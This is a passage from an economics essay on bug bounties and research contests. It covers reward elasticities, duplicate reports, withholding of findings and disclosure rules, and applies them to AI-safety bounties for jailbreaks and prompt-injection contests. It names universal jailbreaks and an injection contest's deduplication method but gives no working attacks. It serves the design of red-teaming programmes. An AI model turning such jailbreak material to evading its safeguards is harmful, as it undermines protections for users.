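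A base rate of 0.33 a month works out to about six top-tier bugs in the year and a half before the increase, compared with about 20 in the six months after it. If researchers had happened to find 12 in the first period instead of six, the same calculation would give an elasticity of about 3.2. The 95 percent interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44, so the data support a strong response but leave its size very uncertain. Google also redrew the columns of its reward table in the same month as the increase, so the top tier may not mean quite the same thing before and after.

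The estimate for exceptional reports is also fragile. An earlier version of the paper gave 5.66 reports a month after the pay increase and an elasticity of 2.16, with an interval from 0.70 to 9.00. Both versions suggest that researchers wrote more exceptional reports, but it is unclear whether the number of reports rose proportionally more than pay.

There are also reasons to expect real differences. Under the old table, a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers paid up to $31,337 whether it was in one of the most sensitive products or an ordinary one, so researchers had little financial reason to choose the harder target. The new table paid $101,010 for such a flaw in one of the most sensitive products and $75,000 in an ordinary one. Researchers can choose which product to attack and how carefully to write up a flaw, but how much damage it could do is partly luck. Wang and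 colleagues suggest that researchers were already finding most of the easy bugs they could and had spare capacity for hard ones.

The share of bugs in Google's ordinary products, shown in the third column of the table, fell by about half, while the share in its least important products stayed the same. It looks as if some researchers moved from ordinary products to more important ones, while the people who report minor problems carried on as before.

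Another weakness of elasticities based on average payments is that the average depends on which bugs arrive as well as on the published rewards. The average payment rose by 76 percent in the comparison programmes even though their published rewards hadn't changed. It rose by 177 percent in the main programme, partly because more of the bugs were valuable. The elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs therefore probably understates the effect of a general pay rise.

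Even so, the extra bugs were expensive. Google's estimated monthly spending (the number of bugs times the average payment) rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. Each additional bug therefore cost roughly $11,500, compared with an average of $1,507 before the change. A standing bounty has to pay the new rate to everybody, including people who would have reported the same bug for the old one. Raising only the top reward limits this waste, because few people were reporting bugs that qualified for it anyway.

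### Who found the extra bugs

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had sent Google a report before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans were the main source of the additional high-value bugs. Their total output didn't rise, so they seem to have moved their effort to harder targets and better reports.

The number of newcomers to the programme stayed flat and, as before, most of them never found a valid bug. But newcomers found a larger share of all the bugs than in earlier six-month periods, because a few of them were extremely productive.

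Wang and colleagues explain this with two types of researcher. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a Google product, or look for bugs as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising the reward further makes little difference to them. Professionals treat bug hunting as a serious source of income and go where the rewards are higher. An early HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 researchers gives a rough idea of how common professionals are. According to Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, about 14 percent earned at least 90 percent of their income from bounties, and another 25 percent earned at least half.

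Some of the productive newcomers had probably been working on other companies' bounties. Google was the only large sponsor known to have raised its rewards in this period, which made it more attractive compared with its rivals. If all the sponsors had raised their rewards, each might have gained much less. Google's gain may also have been partly a loss for the companies those researchers left.

It may not last, either. The numbers of top-tier bugs and exceptional reports tapered off later in 2025. Researchers may have found the easiest of the hard bugs in the first months, but so much else changed that year that the cause is uncertain.

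### The low estimate from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found that bounty hunters respond little to money. They studied private records from HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month. In their main estimates, doubling that programme's average reward would bring it about half a report more a month.

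This is close to Google's 0.21 for all bugs. The two studies disagree only if we compare the HackerOne figure with Google's figure for top-tier bugs. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity, so they counted a trivial flaw and a disastrous one as one report each. If higher rewards led a researcher to spend a month on one serious bug instead of four small ones, they would have counted this as a fall in output.

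For this reason, they think their estimate is probably too low. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care little about the reward while the best hunters are more sensitive to it, and the Google data later showed the same pattern. The best hunters matter a great deal because the top 7 percent on HackerOne submitted nearly 40 percent of the valid reports.

The HackerOne study is also weaker evidence about cause. Sridhar and Ng used statistical techniques to account for the possibility that reports might influence the speed of fixes and the number of new programmes, but they didn't do the same for the reward. If a sponsor raises its rewards because reports have become scarce, high rewards will look ineffective. Google's increase is easier to interpret because it came on a single date and applied to some bugs much more than others, but it is one change by one very well-known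 company.

In the HackerOne data, a sponsor's revenue and fame made almost no difference to how many valid reports it received. New programmes on the platform didn't noticeably draw reports away from existing ones, though Sridhar and Ng warn that this could change if the platform runs out of new hunters. Age mattered more, with a programme at the 75th percentile of age receiving 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th. That is a large difference when the median was only four, so a sponsor that wants a steady flow of reports may have to keep raising its rewards or opening new products to testing.

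### Reputation, learning and jobs

If doubling the reward brings so few extra reports, most people who send them must have reasons other than money. Sridhar and Ng suggest experience, reputation and altruism. A beginner who finds a flaw in a famous company's website, for example, can show that work to an employer.

TopCoder offers unusually direct evidence on whether money matters, because only about a third of its algorithm contests paid cash. Its executives said that performance hardly differed between paid and unpaid contests. Rivals also had a similar effect in both, with each extra person lowering the average score by 5.74 points in the unpaid contests. TopCoder publishes every coder's rating, and companies such as Google and Facebook have asked applicants to get one. Coders told the researchers that they took losing personally.

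Boudreau and colleagues tried to estimate how much coders valued each rank from how hard they competed for it. Although only first and second place paid, coders behaved as if tenth place were worth about 37 percent as much as first. They also scored about 138 points with no prize in prospect. These are inferences from a fitted model, but they are consistent with what coders said in interviews.

Sponsors still have reason to pay entrants. TopCoder had spent years building a rating that employers recognised, and a new contest has nothing similar to offer. Entrants also don't all share the same motives.

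Riedl, Füller and colleagues (2024), in *Cash or Non-Cash?*, let people choose their own reward. In a contest for ideas run for a nonprofit, with more than 1,000 participants, 28 percent chose cash, 49 percent chose another reward, and 23 percent made no choice. The most popular alternative to cash was a donation.

In a second study, a randomised laboratory experiment, letting people choose their reward improved the quality of their ideas but not their effort. People who picked cash had worse ideas, and people who picked a donation put in less work. A third study found that people worked less for a profit-making company than for a nonprofit, and less still if the company offered them something other than money. In a fourth, Riedl and colleagues recruited gig workers, who were there to earn an income and had no interest in rewards other than money. Offering them a choice made no difference.

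### Which findings carry over to AI safety

A bounty for jailbreaks is the closest match to Google's programme. Suppose a sponsor pays $500 for an ordinary jailbreak and $20,000 for a universal one. The Google evidence suggests that it should put extra money into the universal jailbreak, where a higher reward might persuade a few experts to spend weeks on the problem. Doubling the $500 would mostly mean paying more for reports it would get anyway. The sponsor probably wouldn't learn quickly whether the increase worked, because chance alone could bring two universal jailbreaks one year and five the next.

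AI tools make the exact elasticities less useful. Wang and colleagues measured human effort in 2024 and offer their results as a baseline for later comparison. A person who can set software agents to search for failures overnight needs much less effort per attempt, so a reward that was too small to interest her in 2024 might now be enough. The tools also make it easier to send in worthless reports, so a higher reward may now attract far more submissions than it did at Google, without a matching increase in good ones.

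Many security researchers already have experience with AI and could respond to larger bounties. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025), 41 percent of the researchers surveyed were already testing AI systems as part of their work. Valid reports about AI had risen by 210 percent since 2024, but the number of programmes accepting them grew by 270 percent over a similar period. Reports may have increased because researchers had more places to send them, so the rise doesn't show that researchers responded to higher pay.

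The TopCoder results are a reason to be careful about the number of entrants in a dataset contest, because typical quality fell as rooms got more entrants. A sponsor could copy TopCoder and divide a large field into small groups, each with its own prize. This would keep entry open while giving middling contributors a realistic chance of winning something.

Alignment research has the kind of uncertainty that favours having many competitors, but the puzzle studies are poor evidence of how many. TopCoder's coders spent only 75 minutes competing and learned how many rivals they had only after they had committed. Someone deciding whether to spend six months on an alignment prize can see that there are many rivals and stay away, an effect neither TopCoder study could measure. TopCoder also identified the best program with automatic tests, while an alignment sponsor would have to judge more papers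 to find the best one.

Reputation probably matters at least as much in AI safety as in programming contests, since the field is small and many entrants would like a job in it. A sponsor can help entrants build a reputation by publishing rankings and winning entries. Winning jailbreaks are difficult to publish, because a working method helps people who want to misuse the model. A researcher who has to keep her best result secret can't show it to an employer, so the sponsor may have to offer her more cash or some other public credit. Experiments by Riedl and colleagues suggest that she will be less willing to accept recognition or a charitable donation in place of money if the sponsor is a for-profit AI company.

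## Why do participants repeat each other's work, and when is that worth paying for?

Repeated work is useful when results vary in quality, because the sponsor can keep the best one. If 20 teams enter a Kaggle contest, for example, they all do the same task but get different scores. Repetition is mostly wasteful when people either find a thing or don't, as when 20 bounty hunters report the same security flaw in a login page and the sponsor learns about only one flaw.

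In some AI safety work, a repeated result still has some value because it helps confirm the first. If a jailbreak works on only half of all attempts, a second person's report helps to show that the first success wasn't a fluke. The result of an alignment experiment is also more trustworthy once a second team has replicated it.

### Twenty hunters and one flaw

Suppose 20 hunters search independently for an easy flaw, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the sponsor has an 88 percent chance of hearing about it. On average, two hunters find it and 0.88 of those finds are first reports, which leaves about 1.1 duplicates.

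| Hunters | Each hunter's chance | Chance that anyone finds it | Expected finds | Expected duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 88% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 18% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 210 | 0.10 | almost 100% | 21 | 20 |
| 210 | 0.01 | 88% | 2.1 | 1.2 |

A sponsor needs about 210 hunters for an 88 percent chance that at least one reports the hard flaw. If they all look for the easy flaw too, the sponsor will receive about 20 duplicate reports of it.

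Hunters who can choose what to look for make the imbalance worse. Suppose the easy and hard flaws are equally harmful, take equally long to look for, and pay the same. When 22 people are already after the easy flaw, a 23rd raises the chance of finding it by slightly less than one percentage point. She would help the sponsor more by looking for the hard flaw, where she would be the first searcher and add a full point. But the sponsor pays her for being first, even if someone else would have reported the flaw a day later. Her chance of being first to the easy flaw is still about 4 percent, four times her chance with the hard one. Hunters would keep joining the search for the easy flaw until about 100 people were looking for it. Higher rewards for hard flaws can draw some hunters away, as Google's increase seems to have done.

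Duplicates do help a sponsor judge how easy a flaw is to find, and therefore how soon an attacker might find it. A sponsor that receives five reports of the same flaw in a week has good reason to fix it first. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied duplicates in two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's 25,358 valid security reports included 3,905 duplicates. But a second person found only 4 to 12 percent of the flaws, depending on the browser and the type of release, so most were more like the hard flaw in the example.

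### Who bears the cost

When a sponsor pays only the first person to report a flaw, duplication mostly hurts the other finders, who earn nothing for their work. In the example with 20 hunters, only 44 percent of the people who find the easy flaw earn anything. The sponsor pays at most one reward but also has to read the extra reports, which seems a modest burden for many sponsors. Open-source maintainers surveyed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) listed duplicates as one of their least common challenges, although one described four or five people reporting the same bug at once.

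The risk of earning nothing also limits how many people take part. In the model in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), people stop joining a bounty once it no longer pays, as in the raffle model. This protects the sponsor from an unlimited number of entrants, but the same risk can deter someone who would need three weeks to find a serious flaw, because she has more to lose if a rival finds it first. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that researchers respond by moving quickly to new programmes and easier bugs, and puts duplicates at 30 to 40 percent of submissions.

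The race can lower the quality of reports too. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) points out that hunters in a hurry leave out essential details. A slower hunter's fuller report may be more useful to the sponsor, but it earns nothing.

### Bugcrowd in the spring of 2020

The Covid pandemic suddenly brought many new people into bug bounties. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) studied the private records of Bugcrowd, one of the two largest bounty platforms. It compared March to May 2020, when many people had lost their jobs or were on leave, with the same months in other years. Bugcrowd had 72 percent more active researchers in that period than in the same months of 2019.

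| | Spring 2019 | Spring 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports, all programmes | 9,525 | 25,864 | +172% |
| Unique flaws, all programmes | 3,444 | 4,232 | +23% |
| Valid reports, public programmes | 5,417 | 17,429 | +222% |
| Unique flaws, public programmes | 1,109 | 1,145 | +3% |

Public programmes received about 12,000 more valid reports, but the number of distinct flaws reported rose by only 36. The newcomers were finding real flaws that other people had already reported. Their work wasn't careless, since 53 percent of their reports were valid, compared with 32 percent for the newcomers of 2019.

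Nearly all the additional unique flaws came from private programmes, and the number of active private programmes almost doubled, from 271 to 517. New targets therefore seem to have mattered more than new people. Zrahia and colleagues estimate that if the number of programmes had grown as fast as the number of researchers, researchers on the platform could have found more than twice as many unique flaws. This estimate assumes the newcomers would have done equally well on fresh targets, which is more plausible for easy flaws than for hard ones.

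The totals also combine programmes that pay cash with programmes that give only points, which help researchers get invited to private programmes. The share of valid reports that earned the reward fell by 70 percent in the points-only programmes and by 30 percent in the cash ones, so duplication rose much less in the programmes that paid cash.

Across both kinds of programme, the average payment per valid report fell by 66 percent, to $122. A year later, the people who had joined in spring 2020 sent 89 percent fewer reports, compared with drops of 43 to 62 percent for earlier groups of newcomers in their second year. Zrahia and colleagues think that many of the 2020 group went back to ordinary jobs. Some may also have given up after losing so many races, but the records don't distinguish between the two explanations.

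### Who joins the search

Gersbach and colleagues model how the fear of duplication affects the decision to search. A sponsor invites n people to look for one thing, such as a software flaw, and offers a prize V. Each person knows what searching would cost her, and finds the flaw with probability q if she tries. If several people find it, the sponsor gives the prize to one of them at random, as in a race that any of them might win.

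Gersbach and colleagues prove that people search only if their cost is below a threshold. Someone exactly at the threshold expects to break even:

threshold cost = V × (chance that anyone finds the flaw) / (expected number of searchers)

A larger prize raises the threshold, so more people search and success becomes more likely. Inviting more people lowers it, because each searcher expects more rivals.

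Suppose the prize is $1,000, each searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw, and search costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If the sponsor invites ten people, those with costs below $279 search, or about three people, and the chance that someone finds the flaw is 78 percent. If it invites 100, the threshold drops to about $100, about ten people search, and the chance rises to 99 percent.

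The result is different if nobody can search for less than $250. With costs spread between $250 and $1,250, inviting ten people gives a 48 percent chance of success and inviting 2,000 gives 79 percent. The chance can't rise above about 80 percent however many people the sponsor invites, because on average only 3.2 of them will search. This may be the more realistic case for a universal jailbreak, where even an expert needs days of work. To do better, the sponsor would have to raise the prize, reduce the cost of searching, or attract people who would enjoy the problem anyway.

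Inviting more people can reduce the chance of success, but the reductions in the paper's examples are small. In one example, going from two people to four lowers the chance from 31.1 to 29.2 percent. If the flaw is hard enough to find, inviting more people doesn't reduce the chance of success.

For a fixed prize fund, winner-take-all attracts the most searchers, because anyone who finds the flaw has a chance at the first prize, while a second prize can be won only if someone else finds it too. A sponsor might still prefer fewer searchers if that saves enough money. Suppose a sponsor invites two people who are certain to find the flaw if they look. Their search costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and finding the flaw is worth $2,000 to the sponsor. The first two rows below are an example from Gersbach and colleagues, and the others follow from their equations.

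| Prizes | Chance of success | Expected payout | Sponsor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 89% | $889 | $889 |
| $750 and $250 | 84% | $720 | $960 |
| $857 | 84% | $720 | $960 |
| $667 | 75% | $500 | $1,000 |

Splitting the $1,000 is better for the sponsor than giving it all to one person, but only because $1,000 was too much to offer. A single prize of $857 does just as well, and one of $667 does better. Gersbach and colleagues show that a sponsor who can choose the prize size loses nothing by using winner-take-all. If missing the flaw would be very costly, the sponsor should want the extra searchers. In this example, a single $1,000 prize is the best use of the fund once finding the flaw is worth $4,000 or more.

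### Entrants who choose the same approach

This model leaves out where people look. In an open-ended contest, everyone reads the same problem statement, and many may find the same approach most promising. Erat and Krishnan (2012) modelled such contests in *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces* and offer an explanation of why entrants cluster in particular regions of the solution space. They find that the breadth of the search grows only with the logarithm of the number of searchers. Going from 10 entrants to 100 would then add about as much breadth as going from 100 to 1,000.

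Clustering matters because entries that share an approach can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are two ways to detect deception in a model, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being workable, and ten teams are enough to succeed with a workable one. If all 20 teams choose the first, the chance of success is 50 percent. If ten choose each, it is 75 percent. The benefit of extra entrants described earlier depends on independent attempts, so 20 similar entries may be worth little more than two or three different ones. Clustering could get worse if entrants all ask the same AI model for ideas.

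### Remedies and their side effects

A sponsor can divide the scope, for example by assigning half the hunters to the login system and half to payments. This may achieve little if both parts already get equal attention. Twenty hunters who each spend one day on each part give each part 20 days of searching, the same as ten hunters per part working two days each. Assignments help more when they send people to neglected parts. Atefi and colleagues counted 1,297 outside reporters of flaws in Chromium's stable releases, which most people use, and only 198 for its development releases. They recommend stronger incentives to test the development releases. But if a part is assigned to only one team, nobody else is there to catch what that team misses.

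Private programmes reduce competition by admitting fewer people. In spring 2019, 57 percent of valid reports to Bugcrowd's private programmes earned the reward, compared with about 20 percent in its public ones. But a private programme shuts out unknown newcomers.

Paying more for novel findings gives hunters a reason to look beyond obvious flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a proposed auction in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw. Easy flaws would earn small rewards, while the reward for hard ones would eventually rise enough to justify the work. However, a hunter who has already found a flaw could gain by waiting to report it if she thinks nobody else is close to finding it.

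Any novelty rule also needs a definition of "the same finding". For software, Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* suggests that the sponsor should pay for a report if it leads them to change their code and the flaw is in scope and of a kind the programme rewards. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because one round of retraining may block hundreds of attacks without showing which ones shared a cause.

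Comparing the text of attacks removes only exact copies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, did this in a contest by calculating a short code (an MD5 hash) from each attack on a given model and scenario. Changing a comma changes the code, so a reworded attack counts as new. When they later compared successful attacks by meaning, they found 63 almost identical ones from one participant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A sponsor paying for every success would have paid for one idea many times, but would also have learned how widely it worked. They left repeated uses of one strategy in their data because they weren't sure how to de-duplicate them.

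Organizers can also split the reward among everyone who reports the same finding. If the total stays fixed and people are risk-neutral, an equal share is worth as much on average as an equal chance of winning everything. Splitting therefore removes the race without changing how many people search. But it rewards fake accounts, since a hunter with two accounts and one honest rival would collect two thirds of the money. Paying every duplicate in full would be worse, because one hunter could sell the same finding through ten friends.

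Sharing the prize also helps when nobody knows whether the task is possible. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu study whether a sponsor should announce the first success and give that entrant the whole prize. If the sponsor promises to announce successes and a long time passes without one, people start to suspect that the task is impossible and give up. If it keeps successes secret, they have less reason to get discouraged, but they may worry that someone has already won. Sharing the prize equally among all who succeed gives them a reason to continue. Halac told Columbia Business School that this design is best when success is unlikely. The sponsor may pay for the same discovery twice, but that can be worthwhile if it keeps people working on a hard problem.

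Publishing known findings would save people from searching for them again, but it could help attackers exploit flaws the sponsor hasn't fixed. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Zhou and Hui (2026) suggest that a platform could share information only with verified hunters. They also examine penalties for duplicate and invalid reports, which make hunters spend more time checking their findings and less time searching. This can leave the sponsor worse off if it depends on outsiders to find its flaws and receives few duplicates. Better tools for sorting reports usually help, as long as they don't cost too much.

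Finally, a sponsor can pay for partial results on the condition that the winners share them. While its $1 million prize was still open, Netflix paid $50,000 progress prizes to leading teams, which had to publish their methods. Other teams could then build on that work instead of repeating it. But everyone may copy the leader, so that the contest explores fewer approaches. A sponsor of alignment research could reduce this risk by giving separate progress prizes to the best entries from several approaches.

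## When do participants hold back what they have found?

A bounty hunter who has found a flaw can report it today for a known reward. She may do better by waiting if she expects the sponsor to raise its rewards, or by selling the flaw to somebody else. Withholding means delaying or hiding a finding for reasons like these. The danger in waiting is that another hunter reports the flaw first, or that the sponsor's own engineers find it, and she ends up with a duplicate. If she is risk-neutral, she gains by waiting when

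later reward × chance of still being first > reward now

Suppose a bounty hunter could earn $5,000 by reporting a finding today or $8,000 by reporting it in three months. She should wait if her chance of still being first is above 62.5 percent. If the risk that someone else reports it first is 5 percent each month, her chance after three months is 86 percent and waiting is worth about $6,860. If the monthly risk is 20 percent, her chance falls to 51 percent, waiting is worth about $4,100, and she should report now. A hunter who dislikes risk or needs money this month will want better odds before she waits.

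| Monthly risk of losing the race | Later reward that justifies waiting 3 months for a $5,000 flaw | Later reward that justifies waiting 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,312 | $6,372 |
| 5% | $5,832 | $9,253 |
| 20% | $9,766 | $72,760 |

Hunters have the most reason to hold back hard flaws, which are often the ones a sponsor most wants to hear about. Second reports of the same flaw were rare in Firefox and Chromium, but those records understate the risk that someone else will report a flaw first during a long wait, because nobody can report a flaw again once the sponsor has fixed it. Even so, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a RAND study in which flaws unknown to the software's maker could survive for years.

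AI tools are making it riskier to hold back a finding for long. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos model with finding 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox, and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Anyone holding back a Firefox flaw that spring risked having it found first by the sponsor's AI tools, as well as by other hunters.

The formula predicts when hunters gain by withholding a flaw. It is much harder to learn how often they withhold one, because a flaw that nobody reports leaves no record. Some hunters would report at once to protect users, even when they would gain by withholding.

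### Waiting for the deadline

In a ranked contest, the sponsor pays nothing before the deadline, so submitting early earns no extra money. It can also help rivals by showing them what score they have to beat. The main reason to submit early is to get feedback.

Entrants can wait until minutes before a deadline to submit their work, as they did at the end of the Netflix Prize. In June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos became the first to pass the target, a 10 percent improvement on Netflix's own film recommendations. Under the rules, every other team then had 30 days to do better. Several rivals merged to form a team called The Ensemble. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos sent its last entry 24 minutes before the deadline, and The Ensemble sent its own with four minutes left.

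The Ensemble finished slightly ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the public leaderboard. On the hidden data that decided the prize, the two teams tied to four decimal places. Netflix gave the $1 million to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because its entry had arrived 20 minutes earlier.

We know that the entries came late, but not why. Both teams may have been improving their programs until the last minute, or one may have held back a finished entry so that the other couldn't respond. The rules gave teams a motive to hold back, since a team that passed 10 percent also started the countdown for everyone else. The tie-break gave them a small reason to submit sooner, and it ended up deciding who won the $1 million.

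A contest that ends with the first success has the opposite effect. Halac and colleagues point out that in a winner-take-all contest, an entrant who succeeds never gains by delaying her report to the sponsor, because the prize won't grow and a rival could take it.

### What public scores do to effort and quality

A public leaderboard shows how strong the leading teams are, which could make weaker teams give up or close rivals work harder. Lemus and Marshall used their Kaggle data to model how teams decide whether to continue, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. They also ran student competitions with and without one. On average, the leaderboard increased both the number and quality of submissions. A sponsor that hides all scores to stop teams from watching each other would probably lose more than it gained.

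Another drawback of repeated feedback is that teams can learn the quirks of the public test data instead of solving the problem. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose the public score depends on 10,000 yes-or-no answers, and a team submits 400 sets of random guesses. By luck, some sets will score slightly above 50 percent and others slightly below. The team reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50 percent, then combines all 400 sets by majority vote on each answer. The combined entry will score about 56 percent on the public data but only 50 percent on new data.

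Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a team a new score only if it beats that team's previous best by a clear margin. The team then learns almost nothing from small lucky gains.

The problem seems to be smaller in practice than the example suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle awards prizes based on the final scores, which are hidden during the contest, so the result is weaker evidence about contests in which the public score decides who gets paid.

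### When a sponsor should keep successes secret

Sponsors also choose what to reveal. Halac and colleagues model a contest whose task may be impossible, in which the sponsor decides whether to announce successes as they happen and whether to share the prize.

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) turns the simplest version of the theory into a laboratory game. Two entrants compete for $40 over two rounds, and each attempt costs $6. The task has an 80 percent chance of being possible. If it is, each attempt has a 75 percent chance of succeeding.

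Suppose an entrant fails in the first round. If the sponsor announces that her rival failed too, the entrant will lower her estimate that the task can be done from 80 percent to 20 percent, because two failures would be unusual if the task were possible. Her second attempt then has a 15 percent chance of success. If her rival also tries again, a success would bring her $25 on average, since the two might have to split the prize. The attempt is worth $3.75 to her, which is less than it costs.

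If the sponsor announces nothing, she knows only about her own failure, and her estimate falls only to 50 percent. She is therefore more hopeful about the task, but under winner-take-all she has to worry that her rival has already won. Equal sharing removes that worry, because she can still collect $20 if her rival succeeded in the first round.

| Contest design | Her estimate that the task is possible | Value of a second attempt costing $6 |
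|---|---|---|
| Announced results, winner-take-all | 20% | $3.75 |
| Announced results, equal sharing | 20% | $3.75 |
| Secret results, winner-take-all | 50% | $2.34 |
| Secret results, equal sharing | 50% | $7.97 |

A second attempt is worthwhile for entrants only if the sponsor keeps results secret and splits the prize equally among those who succeed. If both entrants try again after failing, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 75 percent to almost 80 percent, and it can't go above 80 because the task may be impossible. If the sponsor splits the prize but announces the first success, the other entrant will try to repeat it for half the prize, and the sponsor gains nothing from the second result.

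For contests with more entrants, Halac and colleagues give a rule that depends on what an entrant would do if she knew the task was possible. If half the prize wouldn't be enough to keep her working, the sponsor should announce the first success and give that entrant the whole prize. If she would keep working for an equal share even after all her rivals had succeeded, the sponsor should keep results secret and split the prize equally. In cases between these two, the sponsor should share the prize but announce when so many entrants have succeeded that another share isn't worth the effort. They prove this for contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one.

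A larger prize makes it more attractive to keep successes secret and split the prize among winners, because even a fraction of it justifies more work. But announcing the first success and paying only one winner is best if everyone knows that the task is possible, or if entrants' approaches are so unrelated that the others learn nothing from one person's failure. An alignment contest that attracts very different methods may be close to the second case.

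When the prize is shared equally, an entrant who succeeds has no reason to hide it from the sponsor, since her share doesn't depend on when she reports it. Telling her rivals could make them quit, because they would expect a smaller share, but they would also learn that the task is possible. Halac and colleagues show that when the prize is large enough for everyone to work for an equal share, the announcement would only make her rivals work harder, so she does better not to tell them.

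Deck and Kimbrough tested the theory with 56 people, mostly undergraduates, who drew poker chips from a bag. A green chip meant success, and the experimenters varied how many green chips the bag might hold. When the success rate was 75 percent, people in contests with secret results and equal sharing chose a second attempt 60 percentage points more often than people in contests with announced results and winner-take-all prizes. At the four other success rates, the two designs didn't differ significantly.

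The theory had predicted that winner-take-all with announced results would do better than secret sharing when attempts succeeded 25 percent of the time. But in that case a second attempt is worth $6.06 under winner-take-all and $5.86 under secret sharing, so the prediction depended on people noticing a difference of 20 cents. A more serious problem for the theory is that many people also tried again under winner-take-all with secret results, when it predicted they would quit. Secrecy seems to have kept them going even without sharing. The experiment lasted an hour and paid each person for one choice out of 25, so it is weak evidence about how people behave when they put months of work into a contest.

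### When to announce partial progress

In many research tasks, a team that finishes an intermediate stage learns something its rivals would like to know. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) studies two competitors who must complete two stages in order. The first stage may be impossible, but if it can be done, so can the second. News that one competitor has finished the first stage encourages the other by proving that it can be done, but also discourages her because she is now behind.

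News of a rival's progress is more likely to do harm by discouraging competitors if they already know that the task is possible, so the sponsor has reason to keep quiet. But if they doubt it, silence may lead them to give up, because each competitor may take her own lack of progress as a sign that the task is hopeless. Bimpikis and colleagues show that a sponsor can benefit from withholding the news for a while and then releasing it.

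The sponsor first has to find out about the progress. An award for reaching the halfway point gives the leading team a reason to report it, and the sponsor tells everyone else by announcing the award. In the withholding condition, this increases the reward for disclosing now. The Netflix progress prizes worked this way.

In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare ran a laboratory experiment on when to tell players about an opponent's progress. In each puzzle, players had to choose items worth a set amount without exceeding a knapsack's weight limit. The first player to solve two puzzles won the prize, and the first puzzle had a 0, 20 or 40 percent chance of being impossible. Some players learned immediately when their opponent had solved the first puzzle, some were never told, and some knew they would find out at a fixed time.

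Mostagir and colleagues found that players who learned they were behind tended to quit, and found no sign that the news encouraged them. Players who learned nothing quit more often when the puzzle might be impossible. Giving players this news at a fixed time worked best when uncertainty was high, because it gave them a reason to stay until then. This made it more likely that someone solved the uncertain puzzle and that both players were still competing afterwards.

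A sponsor of a six-month alignment prize could copy this by promising a progress report after three months. Both the theory and the experiment show that a delay can help, but the sponsor can't work out from either how long it should be. Both also covered only two competitors at a time.

### An experiment with forced disclosure

Disclosure can affect more than morale, because people can build on what they see. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this on TopCoder with a real problem from computational biology. They divided 733 people into matched groups. In one group, participants could see and reuse each other's intermediate solutions, while in another, all solutions stayed secret until the end.

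Open disclosure led to fewer active participants and less effort than secrecy did, but participants performed better on average because they concentrated on approaches that were already working. Under secrecy, participants tried a wider range of methods, with more uneven results.

The experimenters set the disclosure rule, so the study doesn't measure how much people would have hidden by choice. It does show what a sponsor gains and loses if everyone's work stays secret. A sponsor who wants to improve a known method for detecting jailbreaks would probably prefer early disclosure. If no existing method looks promising, secrecy may be better because participants search more widely, even though they duplicate some work.

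### Selling a flaw to someone else

Participants in a bounty can sometimes sell what they find to someone other than the sponsor. Brokers buy exclusive access to software flaws for governments and other customers who want to use them. Pesoli and colleagues collect the prices that one broker, Crowdfense, reportedly offered in 2024.

| Target | Reported offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million |
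| Android | Up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari browser | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | Up to $3 million |

Google paid a little over $17 million in bounties in 2025, which would buy fewer than three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's highest price. But a hunter with a $10,000 Chrome bug is not necessarily giving up $3 million. Pesoli and colleagues stress that brokers pay for a working attack that is reliable and hard to detect, which often means combining several flaws. A bounty sponsor needs only enough evidence to understand the problem and fix it.

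The price list is evidence that a rival market exists, but not that many bounty hunters use it. Selling to a broker can be legally risky, and many hunters would object to how the buyer might use the flaw. The list covers phones, browsers and messaging apps. A jailbreak is probably worth less to a broker than a flaw in one of these, because the company that runs the model can change its safeguards at any time without waiting for users to install an update.

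### Distrust and confidentiality

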